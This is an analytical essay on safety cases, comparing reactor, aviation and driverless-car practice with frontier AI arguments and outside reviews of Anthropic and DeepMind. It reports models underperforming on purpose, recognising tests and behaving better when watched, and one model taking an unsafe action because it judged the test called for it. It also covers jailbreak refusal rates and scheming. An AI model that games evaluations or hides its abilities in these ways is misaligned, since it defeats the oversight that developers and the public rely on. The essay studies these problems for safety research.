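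The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published the standard UL 4600 in 2020, with the engineer Philip Koopman as its principal author. A developer following it writes a safety case for the vehicle, and an independent assessor checks the case. The standard has long lists of things the case should address, from sensors covered in mud to people behaving unpredictably near the car. If the developer thinks an item doesn't apply, it has to say why. After release, the developer keeps collecting data that could show a claim in the case to be false, and has to correct the case if they do.

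UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles, no acceptable crash rate, and no rule for when success in simulation justifies expecting success on the road. Developers have to supply these warrants and defend them. This is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes quickly, because a fixed rule might soon be obsolete. But two developers can follow the standard while relying on quite different warrants, and the assessor has no settled one to judge them by.

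In 2026 there is more agreement on asking for safety cases than on what they should contain. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, and American companies carry passengers in driverless taxis based on safety arguments that the companies have largely written and judged themselves. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved draft global rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have a safety management system, and monitor their vehicles in service. Such rules can require a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether its reasoning is good enough.

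Developers now have much more road data than they did in 2020. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by its cars, with nobody at the wheel, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries. The researchers worked for the company, and the result depends on choosing a fair human comparison. Deaths are also too rare to measure well at that mileage. Even so, this kind of evidence can be used to test a developer's safety case against what happened.

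### How acceptance came about

Reactor engineers waited 42 years from the first proposal at General Electric, and 20 years from the Rasmussen report, for a general policy in favour of their method. Aviation was considerably faster. Its first standard appeared in 1982, and the version that governed approvals for about 20 years followed a decade later. Aviation moved faster because regulators could refuse to approve an aircraft, and because manufacturers and regulators worked out the standard together. They could agree on what developers should do without first settling why it worked. In the vehicle industry, the form of the argument has spread faster than any particular warrant in the six years since UL 4600.

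An accident was decisive in getting a method accepted only for reactors, and that method had existed for years before Three Mile Island. Without the Rasmussen report, investigators would have had no ranking of dangers to compare with what went wrong. No single crash forced the aviation industry to adopt DO-178. Accidents with automated vehicles have increased scrutiny without producing an accepted rule. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and California later suspended Cruise's permits after an accident in San Francisco. These accidents showed that particular developers had made mistakes, but not what evidence of safety would have been sufficient.

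None of the three industries has fully shown that its warrant is reliable. Reactor engineers have some evidence that their method can identify the important dangers, but much less evidence that its totals are right. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led three reactor cores to melt at Fukushima in Japan. Lewis's group had thought the Rasmussen report dismissed several causes too easily, including earthquakes. Aircraft engineers have an agreed rule and an excellent record, but they don't know how much of the record is due to the rule.

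Vehicle developers agree least on their warrants but have the best chance of testing them, because ordinary crashes are common. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so a developer with a large fleet can find out within weeks whether a prediction about minor crashes was badly wrong. Reactor engineers could not test predictions about core melts this way, nor can frontier AI developers test predictions about mass casualties.

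## Which warrants do safety claims about frontier AI rest on?

In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), expected more uncertainty in frontier AI than in industries that already use safety cases, because of a "lack of established theory and practice". It planned to sketch safety cases anyway, partly because a detailed sketch shows researchers where they disagree.

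*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews papers on AI ethics and on AI safety. About three quarters of the papers in each group contain the theme that safety claims must be justified before they count as evidence. Safety engineers have also called for rethinking how AI developers argue for safety, as in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

AI developers still have to argue from the evidence they have. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument. A model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards may prevent one, the model may behave well although it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers may vouch for it. The last kind only works if someone has already shown that the advisers behave well, so it adds no independent support. Developers also compare a new model with one already in use. In Toulmin's layout, the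 four arguments that matter now look like this:

| Argument | Data | Unstated rule | Backing offered | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model failed tests of a dangerous skill. | A model that fails these tests cannot cause the harm or help anyone else to cause it. | Expert opinion on the tests, people's scores on them, trials with volunteers | Poor prompting, later improvements, deliberate underperformance, a route to harm that nobody tested |
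| Safeguards | Testers tried to get around the safeguards and rarely succeeded. | Real attackers will do no better than the testers. | Practice in computer security, earlier weaknesses that testers found and developers fixed | Attackers with more time, more people or new methods |
| Good behaviour | The model behaved well in many staged situations. | A model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. | Cases where test results matched later behaviour | A model that recognises tests, unfamiliar situations, rare inputs that trigger failures |
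| Comparison | The model is no more helpful to an attacker than one already in use. | Releasing such a model adds little risk. | The earlier model's record, side-by-side trials | An earlier model that is itself dangerous, a trial too small to detect a difference |

In each case, the claim is that the model is presumably safe enough to release, as far as one kind of harm is concerned.

### An inability argument step by step

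In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One branch of their template is about a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. For the task of finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, the developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.

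The developer can't let volunteers attack a real water company, so it uses capture-the-flag puzzles as proxy tasks. In these puzzles, the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The argument starts from the puzzle results.

| Step | Rule it needs | Standing of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieved few of the strings, so it did badly at the puzzles. | A solver who hasn't retrieved the string hasn't solved the puzzle. | **Accepted.** Grading is automatic and unambiguous. |
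| Testers tried many prompts, tools and rounds of extra training, so they didn't miss a skill through lack of effort. | When more effort stops raising the score, little skill is left to find. | **Disputed.** Attackers may have better data or keep their methods secret. |
| Extra training on worked examples revealed no hidden skill, so the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. | A model can't hide a skill from such training. | **Disputed.** The examples may suit the model badly, or the training may not carry over to new puzzles. |
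| Testers ruled out both problems, so the score reflects the model's real ability. | Nothing else makes a test understate ability. | **Missing.** The template leaves this as an assumption without evidence. |
| The results are below an apprentice's, so the model can't raise an analyst to that level at the puzzles. | Volunteers' scores show what real attackers of each level could do. | **Disputed.** Volunteers have different motives and constraints. |
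| The model can't give enough help with the puzzles, so it can't with real infrastructure. | Help with puzzles predicts help with real attacks. | **Missing.** The template suggests experiments and expert opinion that a developer could use as backing. |
| The model can't enable the easiest known attacks, so the harder ones are of little concern. | What is easier for people is also easier for models. | **Disputed.** Models have uneven abilities, and governments keep some methods of attack secret. |
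| The developer watches for new kinds of attack, so these pose no unacceptable risk. | The developer will notice and respond in time. | **Disputed.** Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a model costs money. |
| Neither known nor new kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk, so cyberattacks don't. | Every attack is of a known kind or a new kind. | **Accepted.** This is true by definition, although small risks can still add up. |

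The template does not include the grades, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses the grades are based on. They present the template as a proof of concept. They also avoid putting a number on acceptable risk, because they think nobody can yet evaluate such numbers reliably for frontier AI.

The two accepted rules, one about grading and the other a definition, give the argument little support. Every rule that would link the puzzles to a water company is disputed or missing. Even if each rule were sound, the steps might not combine into a sound argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a test result can justify several limited conclusions without justifying the chain built from them. In the cyber argument, the puzzles may show what a model did on its own in a practice system, but the later steps are about what an analyst could do with the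 model's help.

### Do test results predict real ability?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring models, and it has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 benchmarks from machine learning and language processing research. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had at least one weakness. The review covered mainly academic benchmarks, so developers' private tests of dangerous skills may be better or worse.

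The most direct evidence comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models also help beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI models scored 0.277 on a virology test, against 0.051 for beginners with only the internet. But on one long-form virology task, the models gave beginners no advantage.

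Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

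The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

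These results show that a high score on written tests is a poor predictor of how much a model helps in a laboratory. An inability argument, however, needs a rule for models with low scores, and the trial only used models with high ones. If anything, the trial suggests that written tests give an early warning, because models beat the experts on them before they made much difference in the laboratory. The rule has therefore gained a little support since 2024, but to test it directly, researchers would have to give beginners a model that fails the questions. Such a model might still help in ways that the questions don't cover. In the trial, 60% of the people with AI uploaded images for it to analyse.

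The finding may also be out of date, since the models were from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA that companies sell.

The inference from laboratory skill to actual harm still depends on expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. That agreement is weak backing, because people who see one another's answers can converge on a wrong one.

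### How far can better prompting and tools raise a score?

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. They can reword the instructions, give the model a web browser, or let it make many attempts and choose the best. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and others, who measured these gains by how much more computing power in training would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed gave gains equal to more than a fivefold increase in computing power, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, extra training on a particular kind of task, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

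Even the wording of a question can change a test's result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions to suit each model. That is more than half the gap between the best and worst models they tested.

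One response is to leave a margin. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from prompting and tools, and has to write a new case once the model has improved by more than that. But the size of the margin depends on a forecast. The forecast matters most if the model's weights are published, because the developer can't then withdraw the model when someone finds a better technique.

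### When models stop failing the tests

AISI wrote in 2024 that models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. That is no longer true in several areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. It adds that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

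On 7 August 2026 OpenAI publicly gave up an inability argument. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as its safety framework defines them, in its forthcoming model Astra. After Astra's release, the security company Irregular tested the model on individual hacking tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

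A developer whose model solves the puzzles no longer has the data for an inability argument. The rule that models which fail the puzzles are harmless could still be true, but it doesn't apply to this model. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI reported 100% on a test called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. But the developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so even an ambiguous high score defeats an inability argument.

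The rule has also lost backing, because testers now have more reason to doubt that a model's failure is genuine. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could deliberately underperform. In 2026 Li and colleagues listed deliberate underperformance among the ways a model that recognises a test could make the result invalid. Newer models also recognise tests more reliably than older ones.

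### What does a failed attack show?

Clymer and colleagues predicted that, as models improved, developers would move from arguing that their models are unable to cause harm to arguing that safeguards prevent it, and OpenAI did so with Astra. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around its refusals, and had people inside and outside the company look for new ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

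This improves the data a lot, but it doesn't make the rule about real attackers more reliable. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). But the attempts aren't independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker before the tenth. The developer needs evidence about both to say how safe a refusal rate of 91.5% is.

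The same refusal rate can also mean different things in different tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite research showing that comparisons of attack success between systems often reflect the way success was measured more than the quality of the attacks. They add that developers almost never publish the protocol behind a red-team summary.

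Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model produces harmful output in either 1% or 0.5% of cases, and we think the two rates equally likely. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

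Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes. Like the reactor-test calculation, this standard assumes that the tests are independent and realistic. For common harms, then, developers have better backing than in 2024 for drawing conclusions from clean results, and they can calculate in advance how many prompts they need.

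Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, a failed attempt lowers that probability only to 40%. A red team's success rate is therefore uninformative unless we know it for both safe and unsafe models. Developers could measure both rates by giving testers some models with known weaknesses and some with stronger safeguards, without saying which are which.

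### Can good behaviour in tests be trusted?

Many alignment tests put a model in a staged situation where it could deceive someone or do something dangerous. The assumption that it will behave equally well in real use is fairly safe if the model can't tell the two apart, but Li and colleagues found that frontier models often can. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. On their scale, a score of 0.8 means a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 80% of the time. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

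Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks. Other evidence suggests that this happens. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Counting only what models write down would miss some of these cases because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

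Recognising a test defeats the rule only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The situations that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious, which could explain the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct but that the test probably called for the unsafe action, which it then took.

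Experiments that change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested are more informative. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested, it became more likely to misbehave in some staged situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises other experiments of this kind. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being in a test made covert actions less common, while Knecht and colleagues found little effect in open-weight models. The effect apparently depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't assume that a reassuring result from another developer's model applies to its own.

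During training, models can also learn what tests look like. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that such knowledge can make a model behave more safely in tests even if it never mentions being tested. A developer who reads the model's reasoning and finds no suspicion of a test therefore can't conclude that the good behaviour will continue outside tests.

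The warrant for inferring a model's behaviour in real use from its behaviour in tests has lost backing since 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator even declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. One possible repair is to make the tests more like real use. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI researchers, who take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This should work well for everyday misbehaviour, but it's less useful for predicting what a model will do when it first has a chance to do something catastrophic, because ordinary conversations contain few such chances.

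### Comparison with a model already in use

A developer can avoid many of these problems by claiming only that its model adds little to existing risks. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify this as a safety argument for cases where nobody knows the true level of risk. They also point out that the system used for comparison has often never been formally certified as safe. If the earlier model was dangerous, a new one that is "no worse" may be dangerous too.

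Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam helped beginners more than Kimi K3, an already available model, did in planning the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. The graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Reflection used the result as one input to its assessment of the added risk. It acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

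A trial with only ten people in each group provides little support for a claim that two models are equally dangerous. Suppose that 20% of beginners succeed with the old model and 40% with the new one. A conventional test would detect that difference less than one time in five. To support the claim, a developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and recruit enough people to rule it out.

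Developers can also use evidence from one model to support a safety claim about another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which allows outside tests of "similar models" to count in the final assessment. This is reasonable when the models differ only slightly, but someone has to say which differences matter. For example, two models with the same benchmark scores may differ in how easily people can remove their safeguards.

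Developers now have better ways, including trials like Hong's, to measure whether one model helps people more than another, but they don't have comparable backing for the rule that a model is safe enough if it adds little to the risk from earlier ones. If each developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, the least cautious company effectively sets the standard for the rest.

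## What have outside reviews of AI companies' arguments found?

By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer use most of its tests of autonomous work to argue that its models were unable to do dangerous research, because the models had reached the top of the tests' scale. It asked its own staff instead. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the resulting argument. METR accepted the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

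### The survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. AI that did research with little human help could, for example, speed up work on weapons or on more capable AI.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an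 easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never answered the question directly.

In Toulmin's terms, the argument has three steps, and each conclusion serves as the data for the next one.

| Data | Conclusion | Rule it needs | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
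| After the follow-up, 15 of 16 staff had given the lowest answer. | Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close. | Staff can judge whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. | AI research is the field Anthropic understands best. |
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research. | It can't fully automate research in other dangerous fields. | AI research is an "early proxy", so models will automate it before the others. | None stated |
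| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in any dangerous field. | The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. | Only full automation brings a serious risk. | None stated |

### METR's three tests and nine objections

METR assessed each major claim on three criteria. Adequacy of information measures whether the company explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily remove by sharing more. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is realistic about how strong its evidence is. Agreement with the claim measures whether METR itself thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or elsewhere.

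The grades for information and rigour are "sufficient", "significant issues" and "critical issues". A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and a critical issue leads METR to disagree with the report's key conclusion.

A reviewer who grades agreement separately can say that a claim is probably true even though the company hasn't shown it, as METR did with Anthropic's overall conclusion. METR agreed with four of the five claims it graded and marked the other "uncertain". In that claim, the only one of the five that works as a warrant, Anthropic said the model's inability to fully automate research was "sufficient" to consider the risk low for now.

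METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The two reviews contain nine objections in total.

| Objection | METR's grade | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. | Significant, until corrected | Data |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. | Minor, until corrected | Data |
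| Only 16 people responded. | Minor | Data |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. | Minor | Data |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers. | Minor | Data |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. | Significant | Qualifier |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. | Significant | Warrant, that staff can judge what the model could do |
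| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is an early proxy. | Significant | Backing |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. | Significant | Warrant, that only full automation matters |

Anthropic could address two of the objections to its data by rewording the report. In its updated review, METR still graded four objections as significant. All four concern a warrant, its backing or the qualifier, so a bigger survey with the same questions would not have answered them.

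If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, they would all have given the lowest answer, so their answers don't show that the chance is "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write down any percentage.

METR doubted staff judgement partly because of its own research. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The programmers used older models and were judging their present work, not what a model might do in three months, so the trial weakens Anthropic's warrant without refuting it. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used would improve with better tools.

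METR thought the early-proxy rule was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Backing could come from comparisons between models and human experts in several fields, controlled trials, and reports from experts who had tried to automate their own work. Without such evidence, it remains possible that some narrow branch of chemistry is easier to automate than AI research. METR did not investigate the rule in depth because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

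METR illustrated why partial automation could matter by imagining AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. Progress might become much faster without full automation. By the autumn, METR and Anthropic were discussing this kind of acceleration more than full automation.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it also had its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any relevant science.

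That argument also needs a warrant, roughly that if a model could automate a science, somebody would have noticed and said so within a few months. This is plausible for a model that anyone can buy, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model, and it works badly for models that only the company's own staff use. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

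### The August report and the factor of two

In July 2026, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy about the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its November assessment, describes the threshold's two conditions in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of AI research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

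In its public *Risk Report* (2026) that August, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

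On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In Toulmin's terms, the public report left out the qualifier. An estimate of 1.97 with considerable uncertainty doesn't support an unqualified "not yet", and readers could not tell how close the figure was or how unsure Anthropic had been. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

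### How the comparison changes the estimate

METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

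The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) ÷ (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

This gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

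One choice that affects the estimated acceleration is where to end the old trend. In Anthropic's own measurements of Mythos Preview and the company's earlier models, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with the break at Opus 4.5. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so one strong model had a very large effect on the second figure.

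The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with several groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The difference affects forecasts because a jump may not happen again, while a steeper trend keeps adding to the gap.

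When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's choice of baseline may also make a further acceleration look smaller than it would against earlier years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score across all developers began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so for the industry as a whole, almost all of it falls in the faster period.

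After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist used this history to challenge its account of the cause, in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have come later from the same change in training. If so, AI assistance with research need not explain Anthropic's speedup.

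METR already accepts part of this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but that does not rule out a better training method. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can use the public scores to argue about the ratio, but without those reasons they can't properly compare METR's explanation with nostalgebraist's.

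It is also unclear what has doubled. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's August claim as being about the speed of its research work, but the threshold concerns how fast capabilities improve. Cotra shows that these can differ a lot, because capabilities improve through both better methods and more computing power. If methods normally account for half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods account for two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

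Better methods depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, Cotra calculates that speeding up progress in methods two- to threefold would take the square of that, or four to nine times as much effective labour. She settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, because ideas get harder to find. Doubling researchers' speed may therefore fall far short of doubling the pace of progress.

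### What Anthropic redacted, and what it said about its threshold

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

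METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them.

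The redactions change the argument that the public has to judge. METR's data are Anthropic's internal records, but the public's main datum is that METR looked at those records and reached a conclusion. The warrant is then that METR judges such records well. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in its favour because the team was probably not just finding what it was looking for.

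In a securities filing in the first week of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers progress that the company observes or expects, so a forecast is enough. Cotra and Anthropic reached the same claim from different data. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was right in August.

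### A review from outside Google DeepMind

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it with little help from the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

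The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly. In outline, it went like this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument is formally valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise was a general rule that served as a warrant, and the reviewers looked for counterexamples to it. The second premise came from tests on proxy tasks.

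They found two accidents that seemed to be especially clear examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, somebody with the right access made one harmful change that ordinary controls failed to stop, and doing so required no stealth.

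DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, but a scheming model might only need to make its change look as innocent as the accidental ones did. CrowdStrike is the better example, because the Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a mark of severe harm. The examples count against the claim that such harm requires exceptional stealth, though they don't show how often a less stealthy model would succeed. The more cautious claim that a model without exceptional stealth is unlikely to cause severe harm could still be true.

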